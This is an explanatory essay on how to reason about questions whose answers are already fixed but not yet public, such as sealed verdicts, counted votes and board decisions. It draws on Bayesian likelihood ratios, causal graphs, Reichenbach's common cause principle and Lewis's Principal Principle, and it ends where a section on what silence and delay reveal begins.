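# Reasoning about outcomes that are settled but not yet announced

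## What a settled but unannounced outcome is

Some questions already have an answer that the public does not know yet. For example, the votes in an election may have been cast but not counted, or a jury may have signed a verdict that the judge will open in the morning. Forecasters, bettors and reporters still put probabilities on such answers. Unlike in ordinary forecasting, later events cannot change the answer, though some may reveal it.

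A tossed coin hidden under someone's hand is a simple example of a settled but unannounced outcome. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter imagines asking someone for the probability of heads before a toss. The person says "50–50". He then tosses the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and grudgingly repeat the number, but Spiegelhalter points out that by now "there is no randomness left—just your ignorance".

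*Chance* is the objective probability of an event, and *credence* is a reasoner's degree of belief. Once a tossed coin has landed, the chance of heads is 0 or 1, but the credence of an onlooker who hasn't seen it is still one half. Psychologists describe the same change in different terms. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, call uncertainty about a random process aleatory and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic.

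In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis (1980) worked out how credence should follow chance. Suppose you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of heads, and then learn that it came up heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If you somehow remain sure about the chance, your credence in heads on this toss should remain 50%, because the record is relevant to the outcome only as evidence about the chance. The onlooker at the covered coin doesn't know the chance, which is either 1 or 0, each with probability one half. The right credence is therefore the average, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Probability is in the Mind* describes a similar case in which someone says that a coin is biased, but not which way. A Bayesian's credence in heads is still one half, even though the chance of heads is anything except one half.

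People have long disagreed about whether everyday chances exist at all. Spiegelhalter doubts that they do outside quantum physics, and many philosophers would add that in a deterministic world, the coin's chance of landing heads was already 0 or 1 before the toss. So chance alone is an unreliable way to identify what changes when the coin lands. A more reliable test is whether anything can still affect the result. A gust of wind or a clumsy catch can affect a coin in the air, but can't change how it landed.

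In this report, a *settled question* is one whose answer is fixed but not yet public. Its *closure time* is the moment after which nothing can change the answer, and its *announcement time* is the moment the answer becomes public.

### From closure to announcement

| Question | Closure time | In between | Announcement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the election? | The polls close | Officials count | Officials declare the result |
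| What did the jury decide? | Jurors sign and seal the verdict | Usually one night | The judge opens it in court |
| Did the drug beat the placebo? | Staff record the last measurement | Data cleaning, unblinding, analysis | The sponsor publishes |
| What was unemployment in March? | March ends | Statisticians gather and process survey answers | The agency publishes in April |

The gap between when an outcome is settled and when it is announced can be minutes or years. On the U.S. Supreme Court's calendar for November 2026, the justices vote on petitions in private on Friday the 6th, and the court releases an order list at 9:30 on Monday the 9th. A lawyer who wants to know whether the court will take a case may spend that weekend on a question the justices have very likely already answered.

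One situation often contains both a settled question and an open one. Fox and Ulkumen's example is the raid that Barack Obama ordered in April 2011 on a compound in Pakistan. Whether Osama bin Laden lived there was already settled, although Obama didn't know the answer and put the odds at 55/45. The raid's success still depended on helicopters, soldiers and luck.

The unemployment row similarly combines two outcomes. The number of people out of work in March is fixed when March ends, but the rate the agency will publish is not quite fixed then, because it also depends on which households answer the survey and how statisticians adjust the replies. All the closure times in the table are slightly too early for similar reasons.

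### Two ways for an event to matter

Let O be the outcome and E some event. The probability of O when we see E happen is a different quantity from the probability of O when we make E happen.

For seeing, the tool is conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition:

P(O | E) = P(O and E) / P(E)

An event E is *evidentially relevant* to an outcome O if learning of E should change one's probability for O, that is, if P(O | E) differs from P(O).

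We use the idea of intervention to define what it means for an event to help make an outcome. To intervene on an event is to set whether it happens by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal process unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of outcome O when we intervene to make event E happen as P(O | do(E)). An event is *causally relevant* if the outcome's probability would differ depending on whether we made the event happen or prevented it, that is, if P(O | do(E)) differs from P(O | do(not E)).

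A barometer shows the difference between evidence for an outcome and a cause of it. A low reading is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021) use this example in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, but mistakenly write that the probability of rain after someone sets the needle low "should be zero". The probability stays what it was before anyone touched the instrument. This follows from their own statement of Pearl's third rule, that P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y) when no causal path leads from X to Y.

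In the encyclopedia entry's example, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each has probability 0.1. Eating the banana does not cause the migraine, but it is strong evidence of one. Someone who sees Cheryl eating a banana should raise the probability of a deficiency from 0.2 to about 0.69 (0.18 divided by 0.26), which makes the probability of a migraine about 0.65. On a day without a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.12. But if a friend decides whether she eats a banana, by handing her one or taking it away, the probability of a deficiency stays at 0.2 and that of a migraine at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 either way.

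Like the banana, events after closure cannot affect the outcome. Causes come before their effects, so no causal path leads from a later event E back to a settled outcome O, and P(O | do(E)) = P(O). P(O | E) can still differ from P(O), because E may carry information about O, for instance if O helped to cause E or if some earlier factor influenced both.

The relevance of evidence also depends on what a person already knows. A rumour about the verdict may be very useful to a reporter in the corridor, but not to the jury foreman, who already knows the verdict.

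### How much an event is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is easiest to use with odds:

P(O | E) / P(not O | E) = [P(O) / P(not O)] × [P(E | O) / P(E | not O)]

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither answer.

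The University of Dundee's *Example: guessing coin 1* is a good exercise because the guess is made after the coins have landed. One player tosses two fair coins, hides them, and truthfully reports whether both are tails. The other player hears that they are not and must guess the first coin. If the first coin is heads, the first player is certain to give this report. If it is tails, the first player gives this report only when the second coin is heads, which has probability ½. The likelihood ratio in favor of heads is therefore 2, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the probability of heads rises from ½ to ⅔.

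The report did not change how the coins fell. In the intervention version, the first player must read "not double tails" off a card no matter how the coins fell. The guesser hears the same words, but the right probability is still one half. Bayes' rule weighs evidence only by how probable it would be under each answer, so evidence from after the outcome counts in exactly the same way as evidence from before it.

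### When closure is not real

All of this assumes that the answer is fixed, and often it is less fixed than it looks. Courts are the clearest example. *Fluidity and Coalition Sizes on the Supreme Court* describes two votes in a US Supreme Court case, one behind closed doors soon after oral argument and one when the ruling comes out. The first vote does not bind anyone, so an outsider who hears about it might wrongly take the case as settled. Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996), in *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, found that at least one justice under Chief Justice Warren Burger changed position in 36.6% of cases, and that individual justices switched 7.5% of the time (quoted in Black and Johnson 2018, *Behind the Velvet Curtain*). Maltzman and Wahlbeck attribute most switches to strategic considerations of policy, so the bargaining after the first vote is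 part of how the court decides.

If nine justices each switched independently 7.5% of the time, about half of all cases would have at least one switch. The real share is 36.6%, so switches must cluster in particular cases. Because many switches leave the winner unchanged, the result must flip in a smaller share of cases, probably much smaller.

The famous switched vote is Chief Justice John Roberts's in the 2012 challenge to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-care law. A few days after the ruling, Jan Crawford of CBS News reported that Roberts had first agreed with the four conservative justices that the individual mandate, the duty to buy health insurance, was unconstitutional. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *CBS News: Roberts Switched His Vote On Health Care* (2012), Roberts took on the majority opinion, changed his mind while writing it, and upheld the mandate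 under Congress's power to tax.

Crawford relied on unnamed insiders, and the justices' notes of that conference are not public. But Joan Biskupic's 2019 biography of Roberts supports the account that he initially voted against the mandate. According to The Hill's *Book offers new details of Chief Justice Roberts’s negotiation with liberal justices*, the biography also says Roberts at first voted to uphold the law's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and later changed his position on that too. In May the liberal justices were still unsure of Roberts's vote for the mandate.

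Nobody outside the court knows why Roberts switched. Crawford wrote that outside pressure grew during the six weeks after the conference, and also that some informed observers flatly reject the idea that Roberts gave in to it. For a forecaster the dispute matters less than the fact that it can arise at all. Events in April and May could have influenced the result, so the question was open. Someone who had learned of the conference vote and treated it as closure would have been nearly certain, and wrong. (Even the announcement was briefly unreliable: Howe (2019), in *Decade in review*, recalls that some television networks reported that the court had struck the mandate down.)

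The same thing seems to have happened more recently. Above the Law's *Samuel Alito was the big Supreme Court loser this term* (2024) relays Biskupic's report for CNN that Justice Samuel Alito was assigned to write the majority opinion in two cases of the 2023–24 term but lost the majority because his drafts went too far.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 on when a judge's vote becomes final. Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, died on 29 March 2018. Eleven days later, the court issued an opinion that listed Reinhardt as its author and counted his vote. Without that vote, only five of the ten living judges supported the opinion. The court explained in a footnote that voting had finished and the opinions were final before Reinhardt died. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Jim YOVINO, Fresno County Superintendent of Schools v. Aileen RIZO* (FindLaw). It held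 that the vote did not count, because judges may change position "up to the very moment when a decision is released". On this view, a federal court's decision is not settled until it is announced, so a judge's death in the last fortnight before release can change which opinion becomes binding precedent.

Elections and verdicts are less firmly settled before they are announced. The ballots stop changing when the polls close, but the winner also depends on which ballots officials accept, and recounts and lawsuits can change that for weeks. In many American courts, a party may have each juror asked to confirm the verdict when it is read, and a juror who disowns it then can undo it.

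Whether an outcome is settled also depends on the wording of the question. Forecasting questions commonly resolve on an announcement ("Will the agency report a rate above 4% by 10 April?"), which later events can delay or prevent. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not collect its household survey for October, and it never published an unemployment rate for that month. The state of the labour market in October was settled, but a question about the published rate also depended on whether the Bureau would publish one.

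Before treating a question as settled, then, it is worth asking:

- Who could still change the answer, and does any rule stop them?
- Which act makes it binding: the vote, the signature, the filing or the certification?
- Is anyone still adding to it, through late ballots, survey replies or decisions about which data to exclude?
- Could a recount, a poll of the jury or a court reopen it before the question resolves?
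- Does the question resolve on the fact or on an announcement, and what happens if none comes by the deadline?
- How good is the evidence that closure has happened at all? A published schedule shows only when it was due.

### Splitting the probability

If the answers leave doubt, the doubt can go into the arithmetic. Let c be the probability that the question is closed. Then

P(O) = c × P(O | closed) + (1 − c) × P(O | still open)

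Suppose a reporter says that a jury has sealed its verdict, and you think there is a 0.9 probability that this is true. You put the probability of conviction at 0.7 if the jury has finished and 0.6 if it is still deliberating, so your overall forecast is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Overnight, a newspaper prints a damning story about the defendant, which would raise the probability of conviction by 0.2 if the jurors were still deliberating and read it. Its causal effect on your forecast is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. In general, a late event's causal effect is proportional to the probability that the question is still open.

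Some news changes c itself. If the judge calls the jurors back to hear testimony again, they have almost certainly not finished, so nearly all the forecast's weight should shift to the open branch.

Some questions resolve yes only if the outcome O has occurred and is announced in time. The probability of yes is then P(O) × P(announced in time | O). If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the result is 0.72. A strike at the statistical agency can lower the 0.9, but it doesn't change the 0.8 because the outcome is already settled.

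Alquist and Baumeister, in *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, suggest that wrongly believing a matter is decided is usually worse than wrongly believing it is still open, because people then miss a deadline or stop trying while they could still help. They assume this rather than demonstrate it, and it concerns people who can act. A bettor who can only watch has no obvious reason to lean toward either belief.

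### Two opposite errors

Someone who has the closure time right can still mistake P(O | E) for P(O | do(E)), or the reverse.

One error is to think that an event can change an outcome that was already settled when it happened. For example, a crowd gathers outside the courthouse after the jury has sealed its verdict, and a forecaster raises the probability of conviction because angry crowds sway juries. This crowd came too late to sway the jury, just as a peace deal signed after the Nobel committee has chosen cannot earn that year's Peace Prize. The error can be hard to catch from the forecast alone, since the probability may need to change for a different reason. The crowd may have gathered because word of the verdict got out, which would make its presence evidence of what the jury decided.

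The opposite error is to dismiss all late news because it cannot change the answer. Someone who does this wrongly infers that P(O | E) = P(O) from the true premise that P(O | do(E)) = P(O). In the Dundee game, they would hear "not double tails" and stay at one half because the coins have already landed. At the courthouse, they would ignore a clerk who has seen the verdict and orders extra guards for the morning. If clerks order extra guards before 60% of convictions and 20% of acquittals, the likelihood ratio is 3, and even odds of conviction should become 3:1.

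## How news that arrives after the decision can still be evidence

Suppose the directors of a company have voted on whether to buy a rival and have sealed the result until Friday. On Tuesday, news arrives that lightning has burned down one of the rival's warehouses, that the company has booked a hotel ballroom for Friday morning, and that one of the directors has told a conference that takeovers usually pay off. None of this can change the vote, but the booking is fairly good evidence that the board said yes, the speech is weak evidence, and the fire is no evidence.

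According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two events occur together more often than they would by coincidence, then one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. A late event cannot cause an outcome that is already settled. So if the two occur together more often than they would by coincidence, either the outcome helped to cause the late event, which makes the event a *trace*, or an earlier factor influenced both and is their *common cause*.

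A causal graph makes this easy to see. Each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect.

| Route | Graph | Example from the board vote |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | vote → event | The company books a ballroom to announce the deal |
| Common cause | earlier factor → vote, earlier factor → event | A director who has always liked takeovers votes for this one, then praises takeovers in a speech |
| Late report | early fact → vote, early fact → report | A newspaper obtains the adviser's memo that the directors read before voting |
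| None | no path between vote and event | Lightning strikes a warehouse |

### Traces, common causes and late reports

Leaks are the most obvious traces, but anyone who knows a result and has to prepare for it may leave one. Staff book rooms, lawyers cancel holidays, and a few people buy shares. Reichenbach thought that traces reveal something general about time. People can learn about the past from memories, documents, fossils and tree rings, but they have nothing comparable for the future, apart from a few predictable events such as eclipses. A forecaster can therefore look for traces of an outcome if the question is already settled, but not if it is still open.

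How strong a trace is depends on how often the same event happens without the outcome. Insider trades are a good example. An insider who knows that the board approved the deal may buy the rival's shares, but so may a pension fund that knows nothing. A jump in the price is therefore weaker evidence than the insider's own order would be, if anyone could pick it out. (The overnight betting surges before the Nobel Peace Prize in 2025 and 2026 raise the same difficulty.)

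An event that shares a cause with the outcome is usually weaker evidence than a trace of the outcome, because we have to infer the cause from the event and then the outcome from the cause. The director's speech is evidence of the director's opinion, which is evidence of one vote among perhaps a dozen. Even a completely frank speech can't be better evidence of the result than knowing the opinion for certain would be. A forecaster's own act can also be connected to a settled outcome in this way, if the same earlier factor influenced both.

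Late reports are a kind of common-cause evidence, but they are treated separately here because it is easy to focus on when a poll was published instead of when it was taken. Suppose a newspaper polls voters on Monday, voting closes on Tuesday, and the newspaper publishes the poll on Wednesday while officials are still counting. The voters' intentions influenced both their answers and their ballots, so the poll is as informative on Wednesday as it would have been on Monday night, unless the newspaper's choice to publish depended on the poll's result. An exit poll is different because it asks people how they have just voted, so the votes themselves influence the answers.

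A leak can be either kind of news. A leak of the result is a trace, while a leak of the adviser's memo is a late report. A forecaster who hears only that "something has leaked from the board" needs to find out what was leaked.

### Why an unconnected event has a likelihood ratio of 1

If the warehouse fire had happened a week earlier, the directors might have read about it and become less enthusiastic. Because it happened after the vote, it could not have affected the outcome, and the outcome did not cause it.

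To see why it then carries no information, treat every event as the product of its direct causes plus some outside input, such as the weather or a director's mood. Arntzenius (2010), in *Notes to Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, assumes that the outside inputs are independent of one another. If the fire and the vote have no causes in common, and neither is a cause of the other, then separate sets of inputs produced them. The fire is therefore just as probable after a yes as after a no:

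P(fire | yes) = P(fire | no), so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The general rule is the *causal Markov condition*. In *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) state that once the direct causes of a variable are known, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. The rule is reliable only if the causal graph is correct. If the directors had arranged the fire themselves, or had insured the warehouse unusually heavily because they expected to own it, the forecaster's graph would be missing an arrow.

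The first of two exceptions concerns events that overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a dart that lands at random on a dartboard where one marked region lies inside another. Hitting the inner region guarantees hitting the outer one, though neither hit causes the other. Similarly, news that the board approved at least one deal this week is evidence about whether it approved this one, because approving this one would be enough to make the news true.

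The other exception is news about the evidence itself. Gebharter and Sikorski give the example of a crime-scene DNA sample that someone in the laboratory has contaminated. The contamination doesn't affect whether the suspect left the sample. But once an analyst has found the suspect's DNA in it, the contamination matters a great deal, because it is another possible explanation. The suspect's presence and the contamination are separate possible causes of the same result, so once the result is known, learning about one changes how likely the other is.

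The company might also hold its annual sales party at the same hotel on Friday. The party is irrelevant to the vote for someone who has heard nothing else, but it gives someone who raised their forecast because of the ballroom booking a reason to lower it again. If the company was certain to book the room for the party anyway, the booking becomes worthless as evidence. So an unconnected event has a ratio of 1 only as long as the forecaster doesn't already know of something that both the event and the outcome could have caused.

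### When late news repeats old news

One fact *screens off* another if the second adds no information about the outcome once the first is known. In Lewis's example from *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, a gun has fingerprints on the trigger. If a court already knows that the suspect fired the gun, the fingerprints add nothing to the case.

Reichenbach's own example, which the encyclopedia works through with numbers, is a travelling theatre company whose two leading actors usually eat together. On one night in ten the restaurant serves them tainted food. After tainted food each actor falls ill with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.1, so overall each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 7.3% of nights. If the leading man is ill, the probability that the leading lady is ill rises from 17% to 43% (0.073 divided by 0.17). But if the manager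 already knows that the food was tainted, her probability is 80% whether the man is ill or not. In symbols, with C for the common cause and A and B for its effects,

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

and the same holds when C is absent.

This is why so much late news deserves less attention than it gets. The director's speech is informative to someone who has never heard of the director, but it has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a forecaster who has read ten years of the director's interviews and already allowed for this opinion in the forecast.

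Forecasters rarely know the whole common cause, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* describes two commuters who don't know each other but both dislike full trains and like dining cars. Whether one of them takes the 8 a.m. train is evidence of whether the other does. Someone who knows that the train is full still learns something about the second commuter from the first one's absence, because the train may also lack a dining car. Screening off requires knowing both facts. Knowing one fact only roughly also leaves something to learn. A forecaster who knows only that a director "leans in favor" can still learn from a speech how far the director leans.

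Even full knowledge of a common cause might not make its effects independent if the cause works by chance. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory whose process makes a chemical 80% of the time, and a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Knowing that the process has started doesn't make the two products independent, since finding the pollutant is still evidence that the chemical was made. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. For a board, it is safer to draw the causal arrows in more detail. If the secretary's memo and the press officer's draft both depend on the vote, knowing the directors' opinions won't make the two documents independent, but knowing the vote will.

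Traces differ from common-cause news because earlier facts can screen off a trace only if they already determine the result. A forecaster might know every director's opinion on the morning of the vote, have read every paper the directors were given, and still put the chance of a yes at 40%. The ballroom booking would then be about as informative to this forecaster as to anyone else.

### A sealed board vote, worked through

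Start with a 40% probability that the board approved the purchase, which is odds of 2:3.

The fire has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds stay at 2:3 and the forecast at 40%.

Suppose that companies like this one book a ballroom in 60% of cases after a yes and in 15% after a no, since they may still want to present some other plan. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, which raises the odds from 2:3 to 8:3 and the forecast to 73%.

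Suppose a director gives a speech that is warm about takeovers within a few days of 30% of yes votes and 20% of no votes. Such a speech is 1.5 times as likely around a yes vote as around a no vote, so it raises the odds of a yes from 8:3 to 4:1, and the forecast becomes 80%.

The order makes no difference, but it matters that the last step used the speech's ratio as if the booking had never happened. This is legitimate if the speech and the booking are independent *given the result*, meaning that among yes votes, speeches are equally common with or without a booking, and the same is true among no votes. The simple graph has this property because the only path from the booking to the speech runs through the vote.

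Now suppose that the enthusiastic director sometimes books the ballroom personally, in the hope of a yes. That adds an arrow from the director's opinion to the booking. The two items are no longer independent, and the forecaster needs the probability of a speech among cases where there was a booking. Here are three possibilities, all of which keep the separate ratios at 4 and 1.5:

| How the items are related | Speech, given booking and yes | Speech, given booking and no | Ratio the speech adds | Final forecast |
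|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the result | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 80% |
| Speech adds nothing to the booking | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 73% |
| After a no, bookings come mostly from the enthusiast | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 57% |

In the last row, hearing the speech after the booking should lower the forecast from 73% to 57%, even though each favors a yes when taken alone. The speech suggests that the person who booked the room was an optimist rather than someone who knew the result.

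The more common mistake is to count copied news as new evidence. If a second newspaper repeats the first one's story about the ballroom and a forecaster multiplies by 4 again, the odds go to 32:3 and the forecast rises to 91%, when it should have stayed at 73%.

Forensic scientists worry about a less obvious version of this. In Gebharter and Sikorski's example, a fingerprint examiner decides, in a close call, that the prints on a murder weapon match the suspect's. A colleague then mentions that the DNA does not match. DNA analysis is generally more reliable, so the examiner changes the report to "no match". The court now hears two results in the suspect's favor and counts the DNA twice, which makes its verdict less accurate even though the examiner's report may have become more accurate.

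Many forensic scientists therefore follow the rule that an examiner should use only information that affects how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, or if it is false. Gebharter and Sikorski tested this rule on six small causal graphs, assuming a court that treats everything it hears as independent. The rule prevented double-counting in four graphs and failed in two, including the contamination case. For such a court, they prefer a simpler rule that the examiner should use extra information only if the court will not receive it. They admit that this makes some expert reports less accurate.

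A forecaster who combines an analyst's opinion with a betting price has the same problem as the court, because the analyst has probably looked at the price. The forecaster can correct for this by working out what information each source reflected before it changed, and multiplying ratios only for the new information.

### Lewis's Principal Principle

Lewis's *Guide* contains a rule about known chances that separates traces from the other routes quite sharply. Lewis called it the *Principal Principle*:

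C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is an outcome and X is the proposition that the chance of A at some time t is x. C is the credence function a reasonable person would have before any evidence, and E is any further evidence that is *admissible* at t. In plain words, if you know the chance of something, your credence in it should equal that chance, whatever admissible evidence you also have.

Admissible evidence affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about its chance. Lewis suggested two broad kinds of admissible evidence, namely facts about history up to time t and facts about how chances depend on history. The record of earlier tosses in the first section is historical evidence.

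Lewis illustrates the other kind of evidence with a fair coin tossed at noon. In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that it fell heads. You are still just as sure that the chance of heads just before noon was 50%, but your credence in heads should now be "something not far short of 100%". The witness needn't have seen which toss was which. If you fully trust a report that nine of ten tosses fell heads, and the noon toss was one of the ten, your credence that it fell heads should be 90%.

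A trace of a finished event works like this witness. If you somehow knew that the chance of a yes was exactly 40% just before the directors voted, the ballroom booking should still take you to 73%, because it is evidence of how the vote came out and not only of how likely a yes was beforehand. The director's speech should no longer change your estimate, because the director's opinion was one of the things that made the chance 40%, so you have already counted it. The speech had a ratio of 1.5 in the calculation above only because the 40% there was a guess.

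This gives a useful test. Imagine knowing the exact chance at the last moment before closure, and ask whether the news would still move you. If it would, the news is a trace. If not, it is common-cause news, a late report or an idle event. (The test is of no use if the chance at that moment was already 0 or 1, as it would be in a deterministic world.)

Lewis called such evidence "inadmissible", meaning that it is so direct that the known chance should give way to it. The word is unfortunate, since in a courtroom it means evidence that the jury must ignore. The evidence is also inadmissible only relative to a time. "What's past is no longer chancy", Lewis wrote, so by Tuesday the chance of a yes is already 0 or 1. Relative to that later chance, the booking is ordinary history and is admissible. It changes your opinion about whether the chance is now 0 or 1. The answer is 73% under either description.

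Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, explains why the old chance is still needed, using the example of a coin tossed in 1900. You know only that the chance of heads was ½ just before the toss, so your credence should be ½, as with the covered coin. You can't get this answer from a rule that ties today's credence to today's chance, because you don't know whether today's chance is 0 or 1. You also couldn't have set your credence at ½ in 1900, because you weren't born. The old chance justifies treating 0 and 1 as equally likely values of today's chance.

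Meacham also warns against applying the principle to a person's current credence, which Lewis did in a later paper. Someone who has seen the coin land heads has a credence of 1 in heads, but under the principle that credence would also have to be ½. Applying the principle to a credence that precedes all evidence avoids the contradiction.

### Objections to admissibility

Lewis wrote in the *Guide*, "I have no definition of admissibility to offer". Critics have found this unsatisfying because the principle is empty if no evidence is admissible and contradicts itself if all evidence is. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, complained that the principle's content depends on a notion nobody agrees about. *Understanding Admissibility* (2023) adds that Lewis's second version of the principle, which defines chance by the credence one should have given all of history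 and the laws, follows from the first only if history and the laws are themselves admissible.

In the 2010 paper, Meacham defined admissible evidence by requiring Lewis's two versions to agree. Evidence is admissible, relative to a claim about a chance, if it rules each possible combination of a complete history up to time t and a complete theory of chance either entirely in or entirely out. Facts about the past meet this condition, but a fact about what happened after t generally doesn't, since the same history could have continued either way.

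This definition is precise, but it makes both the warehouse fire and the ballroom booking inadmissible, since both happened after the vote. Meacham deals with the fire separately, holding that if inadmissible evidence is independent of the outcome, credence stays equal to the earlier chance. So on this definition, a late event's being inadmissible means only that the earlier chance no longer determines the forecaster's credence by itself. The forecaster still has to work out whether the event is informative.

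The philosopher Schwarz, in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, has a version that suits forecasters better. Schwarz treats chance as an expert who may lack some of your information. You shouldn't simply adopt the expert's probability for A. You should adopt the probability that the expert would give to A on learning what you know. If f is the chance function, then

P(A | the chances are f, and E) = f(A | E)

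No admissibility clause is necessary. Evidence counts as admissible if f(A | E) = f(A), which is just a likelihood ratio of 1. In the board case the chance of a yes followed by a booking is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the chance of a booking either way is 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.33. Dividing gives 73% again. The fire and the speech come out as admissible and the booking as inadmissible, which matches the causal graph. (Lewis and Ned Hall later added a further condition, for theories on which the chance function is not certain that it is itself the right one.)

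Much of the literature concerns stranger evidence than hotel bookings. Hall calls anything that brings news of a chance event before it happens a "crystal ball". Lewis thought such news should override the chances. In a 1994 paper he called it an "obvious blunder" to keep your credence in heads at ½ when you know that a fair coin will fall heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses. Price (2011) explains Hall's reply in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. Hall holds that no evidence is ever inadmissible, and that if a crystal ball really works, the chance was never ½.

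Meacham reaches the same conclusion by arguing that if an infallible crystal ball has already shown heads, then history up to now guarantees heads, so the chance of heads is 1. Schwarz extends the argument to oracles that are reliable but not infallible. Either the laws of nature make the oracle's predictions likely to be right, in which case a prediction of heads reveals a high chance of heads, or its record is pure luck, in which case nobody should trust it.

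These replies seem right about crystal balls, but we still need something like Lewis's distinction when a question is settled. A trace exists because the outcome has already happened, so it can be reliable even though the earlier chance was 40%. Schwarz notes in an update that evidence is always part of history up to now, and so is always admissible. That is true if "now" is also the time of the chance, which amounts to choosing the later of the two descriptions above. Price points out that Hall and Lewis agree on which credences are rational and disagree only on what to call the chances. But Price also finds Lewis's treatment of such evidence hard to reconcile with Lewis's own causal decision theory.

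The most recent attack is mathematical. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, first show that evidence can be admissible at a time only relative to a particular outcome. If E were admissible for every outcome, including E itself, and the chance of E were 0.3, the principle would require a credence of 0.3 in E given E, but the laws of probability require 1. Lewis had conceded by 1994 that admissibility is relative in this way.

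They then take the common view that admissible evidence must leave the probability of the outcome exactly unchanged, and show how rarely this happens. On a fair six-sided die, the probability of a 4 or a 5 is ⅓, and it stays ⅓ if you learn that the number is odd. On a fair five-sided die the probability is ⅖, and any news that rules out a face changes it, because 4 and 5 can't make up exactly two-fifths of a smaller set of faces. The same is true for any prime number of equally likely possibilities. As the number of possibilities grows, two events picked at random are almost never exactly independent. Wroński and colleagues would rather drop admissibility altogether.

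The result is less worrying for causal graphs than it sounds. Separate processes produced the fire and the vote, so they are not like two events picked at random from one large set. If the vote has five possible outcomes and the weather seven, and all 35 combinations are equally likely, every fact about the vote is exactly independent of every fact about the weather. Exact independence is probably rare among events that share causes, but a forecaster doesn't need it. A likelihood ratio of 1.01 moves a forecast from 40% to 40.2%. Lewis similarly suggested in 1994 that admissibility comes in degrees, and Wroński and colleagues object that he gave no argument for it. With likelihood ratios, no further argument is necessary because Bayes' rule gives the size of the error.

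In *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles*, Wallmann and Hawthorne (2018) argue that several kinds of innocent-looking statements are inadmissible on any Bayesian account. Hawthorne and others had also argued that the Principal Principle, with some plausible assumptions about admissibility, forces a reasonable person to give certain propositions a credence of exactly ½. Wroński and colleagues offer a counterexample with three possible worlds, whose probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The principle holds there, but no proposition has a probability of ½ because every probability is a whole number of sevenths. They acknowledge that one could avoid the counterexample by rejecting one of the argument's extra assumptions. Either way, intuition is a poor guide to which statements are harmless, so it is better to estimate the ratio.

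### Late pressure that began early

Late events are difficult to assess when they look like attempts to influence a decision that has already been made. Suppose that on Wednesday, after the directors have voted, the company's main lender publicly warns that it will call in its loans if the purchase goes ahead. The warning may still be evidence of how the directors voted, so its likelihood ratio need not be 1, even though it came too late to influence them.

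But lenders don't usually begin with a press release. This one may have put pressure on the directors in private before they voted, in which case the graph is:

private pressure → vote
private pressure → public warning

Suppose that before Wednesday you put the probability of private pressure at 20%, and the probability of a yes at 20% with pressure and 45% without it, for a weighted average of the original 40%. Suppose also that a lender goes public 50% of the time if it has tried private pressure and 5% of the time if it hasn't. The warning then raises the probability of private pressure to 71% (0.10 divided by 0.14), and the forecast falls to 0.71 × 0.2 + 0.29 × 0.45, or about 27%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.56.

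The late warning did not affect the vote. If a hacker had posted it from the lender's account, the forecast should have stayed at 40%. Someone who already knew about the private pressure and had allowed for it should not have changed their forecast either.

The lender may, however, have already heard the result. A lender that knows the board said no has little reason to threaten anyone, while one that knows the board said yes may be trying to stop the deal before it closes. The warning would then be a trace of the decision, and evidence for a yes rather than against it. If an informed lender issues a warning after 60% of yes votes and 5% of no votes, the likelihood ratio is 12, and the forecast probability of a yes should rise from 40% to 89%.

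A forecaster who doesn't know whether the lender has learned the result has to weight the two cases by their probabilities. With these numbers, and if the lender was equally likely to hear of a yes or a no, the effects cancel when the probability that the lender knows is 12%. The warning should lower the forecast if that probability is smaller and raise it if it is larger.

The test from the Principal Principle separates the two cases. Someone who knew the exact chance just before the vote would not need news of private pressure, because that chance already reflected the pressure. They would still want to know whether the lender had heard the result.

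## What silence and delay reveal

Often a day passes with no news, the board's result still sealed and no ballroom booked. Whether a day without news should change a forecast depends on whether the question is still open or already settled.

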